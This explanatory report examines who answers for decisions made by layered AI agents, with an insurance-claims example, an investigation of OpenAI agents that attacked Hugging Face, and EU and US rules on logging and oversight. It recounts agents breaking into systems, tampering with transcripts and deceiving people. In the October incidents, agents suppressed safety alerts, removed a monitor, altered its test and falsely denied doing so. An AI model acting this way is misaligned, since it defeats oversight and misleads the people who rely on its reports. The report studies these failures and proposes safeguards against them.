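They first tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These tests make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easy.

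The investigators then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of the actions took place at moments when an agent had seen the time, and the reconstructed times for these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten took place between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

The reconstruction is therefore good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to tell which of two agents acted first. For example, three agents seem to have made a discovery shortly before the agent that announced it to the others, which METR says may be due to inaccurate times. Twenty actions are also too few to reveal the rare large errors that METR expects near the start and end of transcripts and wherever known times are sparse.

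### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. In that time, they used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits (prepaid use of AI models) that OpenAI supplied for free. Their AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The analysts ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

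Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He added that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Many of the claims from an open-ended search for interesting behaviour did not hold up when checked more closely.

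The analysts often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

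So the second analyst's review made this account worse. Both analysts ran on the same model, and the second had seen the first's conclusions. Controlled tests suggest that either factor could make a second check less useful, but this case doesn't show which one was responsible.

The investigators tried to spot-check the work by hand but found it hard, because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without its context, which could be millions of words long. The analysts' reports were also long and confusing, and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to trust the analysts to a substantial extent. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this would have been impossible in six days without AI.

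METR lists several things it can't rule out:

- Agents may have falsified some entries too subtly for anyone to notice, or edited transcripts afterwards without leaving a trace.
- There may be clearer cases of agents deceiving people than the ones it found.
- The AI analysts may have lied or deliberately given a misleading picture. METR noticed no specific case of this, but isn't confident that it would have.

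METR considers large-scale falsification unlikely because, if it had happened, METR would expect to find some cases between the small tests it saw and a perfect cover-up. The argument is reasonable, but the investigators relied on the same analysts to find those intermediate cases.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this as only a narrow slice of the episode. The investigation did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also left out how the behaviour arose, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own inquiry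 was sound.

The resulting account explains in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to notice for a week. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI for that explanation, and the company admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

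METR thinks the exercise sets an excellent precedent for independent investigations. The strongest support for this is the first completeness test, which led OpenAI to share about four times as many transcripts. But OpenAI could have refused. Platformer points out that the company gave outsiders access voluntarily and didn't have to publish this much detail.

### Two coding jobs in October

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the incidents to October 3 and October 6. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes how the instructions changed.

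In the first job, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from staff feedback in the chat app Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. The agent decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent, a second agent it directed, agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts.

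In the second job, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from an existing example. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent handed the work to a subagent, it worded this rule less strictly, and both agents took the new wording as permission to leave the monitor out.

| | October 3 | October 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Post nothing in Slack while searching | Never disable the monitor |
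| What the subagent was finally told | Suppress the safety alerts | Monitor "as appropriate" to the example |
| Effect | The monitor kept running, but its alerts reached nobody | The new code had no monitor |
| What the agent told the user | It had sent no messages | The work was done and, when asked, it had not removed the monitor |
| What stayed on record | The monitor's findings and the agents' deliberations | The agents' deliberations and the false denial |

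The agent's October 3 report was true but left out the important part, and the October 6 report was false. A user who read only these reports would not have learned that safeguards were missing. Automated tests would not have helped with the second job either, because the agents had also changed the test meant to guarantee monitoring.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer already had to approve actions by the company's internal coding agents and was supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has since given it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, OpenAI will also require a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are adequate, for agents' workloads, and will automatically stop workloads without a valid one.

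OpenAI does not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring specifically. It plans to compare their behaviour in paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point in the work and examine the models' internal activity.

### How much traffic the monitor could cover

OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent had launched new software that the monitor did not cover, although the monitor still covered the agent itself.

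METR and Redwood had already studied OpenAI's monitoring coverage in a separate pilot that summer. CNA reported in October that they had estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

A monitor that detected 80% of misbehaviour in eligible traffic would have caught only 60% to 75% of all misbehaviour, and less if agents were more likely to misbehave in unmonitored traffic.

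The researchers also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and that OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot. The estimate may therefore be out of date.

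Readers can't check the estimate themselves. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, may explain under its terms how any removals affect its conclusions. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

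### Records, calibration and stopping an agent in time

The July investigation shows that flawed records can still support firm conclusions if people measure the flaws. The October incidents show that when agents delegate work, the most important entries are the instruction an agent received and the one it passed on. If both are recorded, a program could compare them and hold any job in which a rule such as "never disable the monitor" became weaker. At the insurer, the same program could catch an agent that turned "check every refusal" into "check refusals where appropriate".

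Calibration was much weaker. The investigators tested their transcripts and reconstructed times against random samples or known answers, but METR's account of the twelve searches gives no miss rates. A search for agents that considered alerting people to the attack returned ten results. Only three to six were genuine, and nobody knows how many real cases the search missed. Results also depended heavily on the criteria. A strict search found at least 20% of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%.

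OpenAI's revised reviewer needs calibration too. Even if it blocked exact repeats of both October incidents, it might still catch as few as 22% of similar attempts. It would have to block all of about 30 varied test cases for OpenAI to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them. Calibration also can't make up for the traffic that OpenAI's monitor never received.

Neither safeguard stops an agent unless someone, or some other system, acts in time. In July, the transcripts contained clear evidence of the message board days before OpenAI understood what was happening. One agent had written, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". On October 3, the monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either of the October runs, and OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately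 pages its security team.

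## Who answers for a decision that passed through several layers?

Suppose the one-in-twenty draw had missed letter 58213. The wrong refusal would have gone out, and the customer would have paid for the water damage and complained in May. The insurer would then face three questions:

- Traceability: which steps led to the result? The worker overlooked the plumber's report, and the checker never received it because of its ten-page limit.
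- Responsibility: who had the duty and the power to prevent it? Approval 88 names the manager who accepted that limit.
- Liability: who pays? The insurer owes the customer the claim, and might recover part of its costs from the checker's vendor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Looking only at who pays leaves out answerability, the duty to explain what happened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and possibly impose sanctions. The manager behind approval 88 might owe the insurer's board an explanation of the page limit, while the customer needs to hear from someone who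 can pay the claim.

According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a decision that passes through several layers may leave nobody to blame, nobody who can explain it, or nobody in a position to prevent harm.

### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say who should answer for its failures. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, describe four levels of the problem. First, often no one at a company is responsible for every development decision. Second, separate groups write separate parts, partly with other companies' code. Third, the finished system depends on other systems. Fourth, the hardware can fail.

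AI increases the number of people involved in a decision, because companies build on models that others trained for general use. If the insurer's checker misreads exclusions, the model's provider may share the blame for not making clear what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a solvable technical challenge.

Companies can also avoid blame by treating errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. Calibration could give the insurer the same excuse by showing that its checker misses about 800 faults a month. Even if no one made a mistake specific to letter 58213, whoever decided that 800 misses a month were acceptable should answer for that decision.

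### Moral crumple zones

When many people share control, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which makes the technology look faultless.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

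In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish objects to ending the inquiry with the operators' mistakes, but does not claim that the operators were blameless. The Three Mile Island operators did make the accident worse, and there were concerns that the Uber driver had been looking at a phone.

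Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. This happened in the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. The insurer should therefore trace a failure through every layer before it says who is responsible.

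In a medical example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a chatbot recommends drugs that a patient should not take, and the nurse who checks its output gets the blame. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people who bear responsibility need both discretion and something to lose, but people in moral crumple zones have something to lose and no discretion. If one of the insurer's handlers had approved the refusal, the insurer should first ask whether that handler had time to read page 14 and the authority to pay the claim.

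### How authority gets lost between agents

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe an "attribution gap", in which an agent has a valid identity but nothing links its action to a task that a person approved. They consider such an action more dangerous than one without valid credentials, because it looks legitimate.

Suppose a manager at the insurer tells an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to pay approved water damage claims of up to $2,000 by Friday. The orchestrator tells a payment agent to "pay the outstanding claims", and the next Monday the payment agent asks the bank to send someone $9,000. The bank sees a valid credential and makes the payment. The bank's records show the payment agent, but not the manager, the limit or the deadline. OpenAI's agents weakened a rule in a similar way when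 they passed on work in October.

Surapani and colleagues identify three problems for anyone who investigates such a case:

- Correlation: several agents act at once and log in different formats, so the investigator has to work out which entries belong together.
- Preserved context: the approved task and its limits must reach the final action, but agents along the way may shorten or drop them.
- Reconstruction over time: every log must remain available, consistent and searchable. If the orchestrator's log expires after 30 days, the bank's record can't show what the manager approved.

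In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Some of the other 72% can probably do so in some of theirs.

### What must travel with each handoff

To close the gap, each agent should pass on the approval and its limits along with the work. The manager's instruction might produce these two handoffs:

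| | Manager to orchestrator | Orchestrator to payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 112, by the payments manager | 112, by the payments manager |
| Task | Pay approved water damage claims | Pay claim 70415 |
| Limit | $2,000 per claim | $1,850 |
| Recipient | Customers' accounts on file | This customer's account on file |
| Valid until | Friday, 17:00 | Friday, 17:00, or after one payment |
| May delegate | Once | No |
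| Source of the request | Manager's instruction | Handoff 1 |

The limits can narrow but never widen. A program outside the AI model should check the payment against them just before the money leaves. This check would have stopped the $9,000 payment because of both its amount and its date.

The source of a request matters because agents also read text from strangers. In an invented example by Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The program refuses because the user only delegated reading the calendar and because the request came from an untrusted source. It doesn't need to recognise the text as malicious. The user can then review the refusal.

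Signing each handoff proves that the holder of a key passed on authority, but not that the manager intended this payment. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve this, and that either a person has to approve the most consequential actions or someone has to prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

Existing products provide only part of this. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Agents links every call to a platform role but does not record which person the agent is acting for. When one agent calls another, it uses the role's permissions instead of a narrower set for the task.

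### Responsibility within teams of agents

Agents may also ignore a problem because it lies outside their assigned task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

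Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who worked on separate parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it endangered patients and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

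Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety was not enough either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements. With both changes, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher than with ordinary teams. The safety lead seems to have helped by getting agents to test and fix the program, while the written requirements made their decisions more cautious.

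In another experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same remedy closed most of it for four of the five models. However, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study covers only Claude models, and none of its teams checked insurance claims. Its findings are still a good reason to make one agent responsible for the finished result instead of telling all of them to care about it.

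### An arrangement for the insurer

An AI safety lead can do the checking, but a person has to answer for it. The insurer could name these accountable owners:

- The head of claims answers for the whole decision, so that customers never have to work out which layer failed.
- The drafting lead answers for the worker's model, prompt and fault rate.
- The checking lead answers for the checkers' criteria, thresholds and calibration.
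- The review manager answers for the handlers' training, workload and time per case.
- The records lead answers for the audit trail.

The drafting lead should have no say over the checker's criteria. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 would make the worker look better by cutting flags from 6,080 to 2,800 a month, but it would also raise missed faults from 800 to 1,900. The checking lead should therefore report to someone outside the claims department. The head of claims could demand stricter checks or hold letters back, but could not loosen the criteria without someone else's agreement.

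Internal auditors should report to the board and should not build or run any of the layers. They could pick a few posted letters each month and try to trace each one to the people who approved the settings behind it. If they can't trace one, the insurer learns about a gap in its records before a customer finds it.

An escalation rule needs a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a default. For example, if a monthly sample of passed drafts contains ten or more faults, the checking lead has one working day to respond. If nobody responds in that time, all refusals are put on hold.

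Any handler should be able to hold a letter, and the manager on duty should be able to stop all refusals without asking permission. Restarting them should require approval from both the head of claims and the checking lead. A stop also has to cancel any authority that agents have already passed on. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to revoke authority mid-task, so the insurer should rehearse doing it.

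*Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes an accountability matrix for swarms of drones, which links the swarm's actions to engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. The insurer's version might look like this:

| Failure | Who answers | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | Head of claims to the customer, checking lead for the miss rate | Drafting lead, if a change to the worker caused new kinds of fault |
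| Wrong threshold | Checking lead, who approved it | Whoever refused to pay for enough handlers to read the flags |
| Lapsed calibration | Checking lead | Drafting lead, if they changed the worker without telling anyone |
| Missing log | Records lead | Head of claims, if letters kept going out after the logging had failed |

No handler answers for a missed fault in this table, because a letter that the checker passes normally never reaches one.

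### When several organisations are involved

The insurer's checker might be one company's product running on another company's model. The model provider knows when the model changed, the checker's vendor knows why the product processes only ten pages, and the insurer knows which letters it sent, so none of them can reconstruct the whole decision alone.

Participants in an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 contributed to guidance on how to divide record-keeping. An agent's developer builds the logging, which should cover the agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs and monitors them for incidents. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer has to keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

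If the insurer runs the orchestrator, the insurer has that last duty, even if every other agent belongs to a vendor. If the insurer buys the whole process as a service, the vendor has the duty, and the contract should state this. The contract should also require notice of model changes, a version number with every verdict, and access to the relevant logs in a dispute.

The insurer chose the vendors and sent the letter, so it should answer to the customer first and divide responsibility with its suppliers afterwards, without involving the customer. It may have a statutory duty to answer to the customer anyway.

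### Graded attribution

Even with complete records, it can be hard to say how much each agent contributed. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose reporting cause, responsibility and accountability separately, and limiting each claim to what the evidence supports. They are especially concerned about "attribution laundering", in which agents spread a harmful act among themselves until no single agent seems to have made a difference.

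Their method reruns the recorded incident without one of the agents and measures how often this prevents the harm. Suppose any of three interchangeable agents could have sent a wrong payment. Removing one prevents the payment in only 5% of reruns, because another takes over, while removing all three always prevents it. HANSARD compares the two results:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all agents

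Here ρ is (1 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.85. A value near 1 means that the combination of agents produced the harm. If instead one agent had looked up the account, a second had prepared the payment and a third had sent it, removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, and ρ would be (1 − 3) / 1 = −2.

HANSARD divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could form. If the three agents are equally important, each gets a third in both cases, so only ρ distinguishes the two cases. The people or organisations for whom the agents acted then become accountable, depending on what they could foresee and whether they could have intervened.

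What an investigator may claim depends on the evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the records | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps in the channels it covers | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | The same, plus reruns that show an effect | A claim about the cause |
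| E3 | The same, plus independent records from other organisations | A claim that names a person or organisation |

An organisation has to prepare for the higher tiers before an incident. For example, the insurer may not be able to reach E3 if it never arranged for its model provider to keep an independent record.

Nobody has tested the HANSARD design as a whole. Sardianos and colleagues say that ρ is uncalibrated, that reruns may be invalid if a provider has changed its model, and that backup agents installed for reliability would look like laundering. They also cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

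The method also seems better suited to harmful acts than to missed faults. If the insurer removes the checker, the result depends on how its software handles a missing verdict. If the software treats it as a pass, the wrong refusal still goes out and the checker appears to have had no effect. If the software holds the letter, the checker appears decisive. Neither result shows who should have given the checker the whole file.

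### Whether accountability can be automated

Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* likewise argues that people must bear all responsibility for what an organisation does, because nobody can assume that AI systems are moral agents.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explores holding autonomous agents themselves liable when they have no identifiable owner. Maritime law can treat a ship as a defendant, which gives claimants something to sanction even when they can't find the owner. An AI agent could similarly have registered capital or insurance to pay for the damage it causes. However, an agent under sanctions might copy itself and obtain new credentials to escape them.

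This would automate compensation, and perhaps some deterrence, but it would not make anyone answer for the decision. A fund can pay a customer without anyone explaining why the checker read only ten pages. It could even protect the insurer, since the paper's historical model, the Roman *peculium*, was a fund that capped what an owner had to pay. If the checker had a fund of $100,000 and caused $300,000 of damage, a similar cap would leave customers to bear the other $200,000. Software can record decisions, send alerts, stop letters and pay compensation, but as long as the insurer has identifiable people in charge, there is no good reason to let software answer in their place.

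### A named person as a shield for the firm

Naming a person can also protect the firm, if that person takes the blame for decisions that others made. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends holding the people who configure an agent responsible. It also recommends strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was at fault, so that firms can't use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. Strict liability would protect customers well. Placing all responsibility on those who configure the agent is riskier, because the engineer who set the ten-page limit may have been working within a budget that someone else set.

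An accountable owner needs a budget, access to the evidence and the power to stop the system. Internal auditors can check whether the owner has ever changed a threshold or delayed a launch against colleagues' wishes. If not, the owner may have had no reason to object, or no real power to do so.

The audit trail should also record what owners asked for and did not get. If the checking lead requested 500 hours for a new calibration and the finance director refused, the trail should contain the request, the refusal and both names.

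## What do laws and standards require?

So far, the insurer has kept records and measured its checker's errors voluntarily. The closest legal requirements are in the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. Those requirements do not apply yet, and none of them mentions AI systems that check other AI systems.

### Which systems count as high-risk

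An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI systems that serve as safety components of these products can also be high-risk.

For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies. The system that refused the water damage claim is therefore probably not high-risk, even if the refusal cost the customer a lot. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification. The final version may clarify borderline cases.

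Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and also sells life insurance. One AI system proposes each customer's premium, and a checker reviews the proposal before the customer gets a quote. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so an insurer that builds its own system is both.

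### When the duties apply

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, so as of December 2026 neither group has to comply yet. Older articles give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU changed it in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

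The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on logging and oversight (12, 14, 19 and 26), but it lets the Commission limit some of these duties for Annex I products where product law already gives equal protection.

Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the insurer launched its premium system in November 2027 and never redesigned it, the high-risk rules might never apply to it. Whether a new model for the checker would count as a significant change is open to interpretation. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

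Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the one that drafts claim letters, must already support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI. The Omnibus softened this duty in July, so organisations no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

### Logging and retention

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

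aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Even this list requires the input data only for matches. An investigator could use it to study false matches, but would have trouble finding people whom the system missed.

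Article 12 also does not require hashes, outside copies or any other protection against alteration. The Act's separate cybersecurity rule mainly covers attacks by outsiders rather than a company editing its own logs.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it. A recruiter that rejected an applicant in January might delete the log in July, before the applicant has found a lawyer.

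The insurer would instead follow the rule for financial institutions in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which is to keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. The retention period therefore depends on that law.

### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

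Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In the trial described earlier, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A regulator could use planted cases to check whether reviewers catch errors, but Article 14 doesn't require them.

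The article requires people to do the overseeing, so an AI checker can't replace them. The oversight only has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't have to read every output. Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. "Separately" could mean that neither person sees the other's verdict, but the article doesn't specify this.

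### Is a checker part of the high-risk system?

The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include any checker that runs on a language model, since its verdicts are recommendations or decisions that it infers from its input. A simple program that recalculates a premium by a fixed formula probably isn't an AI system. Whether the high-risk rules apply to the checker depends on how the insurer obtains and uses it:

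| Arrangement | Do the high-risk rules cover the checker? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor sells the premium system and the checker as a single product | Yes, as part of the product | A strong reading of the text |
| The vendor builds another company's checker into its product | Yes, and the two companies need a written agreement | The text requires the agreement; the rest is a strong reading |
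| The insurer adds a general-purpose model that can block premiums | Probably, and the insurer may become its provider | Interpretation |
| The insurer runs a model once a quarter to look for patterns in old premiums | Probably not | Interpretation |

The written agreement must give the main provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

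If the insurer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The insurer would then have to measure the checker without the original provider's help or choose another provider.

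The Omnibus also excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "quality control" from the definition of safety components. This exclusion doesn't affect whether life insurance pricing falls under Annex III, and it doesn't cover a checker whose failure would endanger someone's health, such as one that looks for overdoses in a medical device's output.

#### Must the log include the checker's verdicts?

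No provision mentions verdicts. If the checker is part of the high-risk system, a flag is clearly relevant to spotting risks, so the log should include it. The argument for logging passes is less direct. Without a record of passes, neither the provider nor the deployer can look for the checker's misses, which makes it hard to monitor the system as the Act requires. The argument is good, but no regulator or court has tested it yet. If the checker is outside the high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't apply to its verdicts.

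#### Must anyone measure its error rate?

No provision requires anyone to compare a checker's verdicts with human judgments. The closest rules require providers to test a high-risk system against metrics chosen in advance, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. A provider could arguably meet them with one accuracy figure for the worker and checker combined.

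Such a figure can look good even when the checker is poor. In the claims example, about 0.9% of the drafts that the checker passes are faulty. If the worker's fault rate were 1% instead of 4%, a checker that caught fewer than one fault in five could produce the same figure. If the worker later got worse, that checker would give the customers little protection.

### Technical standards

Standards are supposed to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. Once the EU has recognised a European standard, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international bodies ISO and IEC write the technical specification for logging, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC connect it to the Act.

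DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, describes the international standard as setting common capabilities and requirements for logging events. In the European drafts, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, and a third part, which appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
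|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft, spring 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Sent to CEN's members for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

The draft European standards still have to go through comments, revision and approval before the EU can recognise them. A logging standard could settle whether systems must record passes as well as flags. Until the EU recognises the standards, providers have to work from the Act's general wording, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties.

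### The October 2026 practices in the United States

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. US agencies must now use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

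Laws and standards deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's rules or human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it, so it is not a control incident. OpenAI's October 3 incident, in which an agent suppressed safety alerts, seems to fit the definition, although it happened during ordinary coding work.

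The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several recommendations on records, monitoring and review:

- Have both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors, and have independent outside auditors assess how well the organisation monitors its agents and detects incidents.
- Define what each agent may do, and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits.
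- Have a shutdown policy that covers monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour.
- After an incident, preserve the model and its working environment as far as the investigation needs them.
- Before restarting agents, confirm that the monitors and logging work.

The advice on preservation addresses what went wrong on July 6, when OpenAI replaced a software store and erased its agents' messages. The advice to attack one's own monitors comes closer to validating a checker than anything in the AI Act does. But these attacks, like planted cases, show only how the monitor handles attacks that the testers thought of, so they can't replace checking a random sample of what the monitor passed.

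In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices. They list monitoring of the model, harness, host computer and network, but not of the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other organisations' systems. Those systems write their own logs, which the agent can't easily edit.

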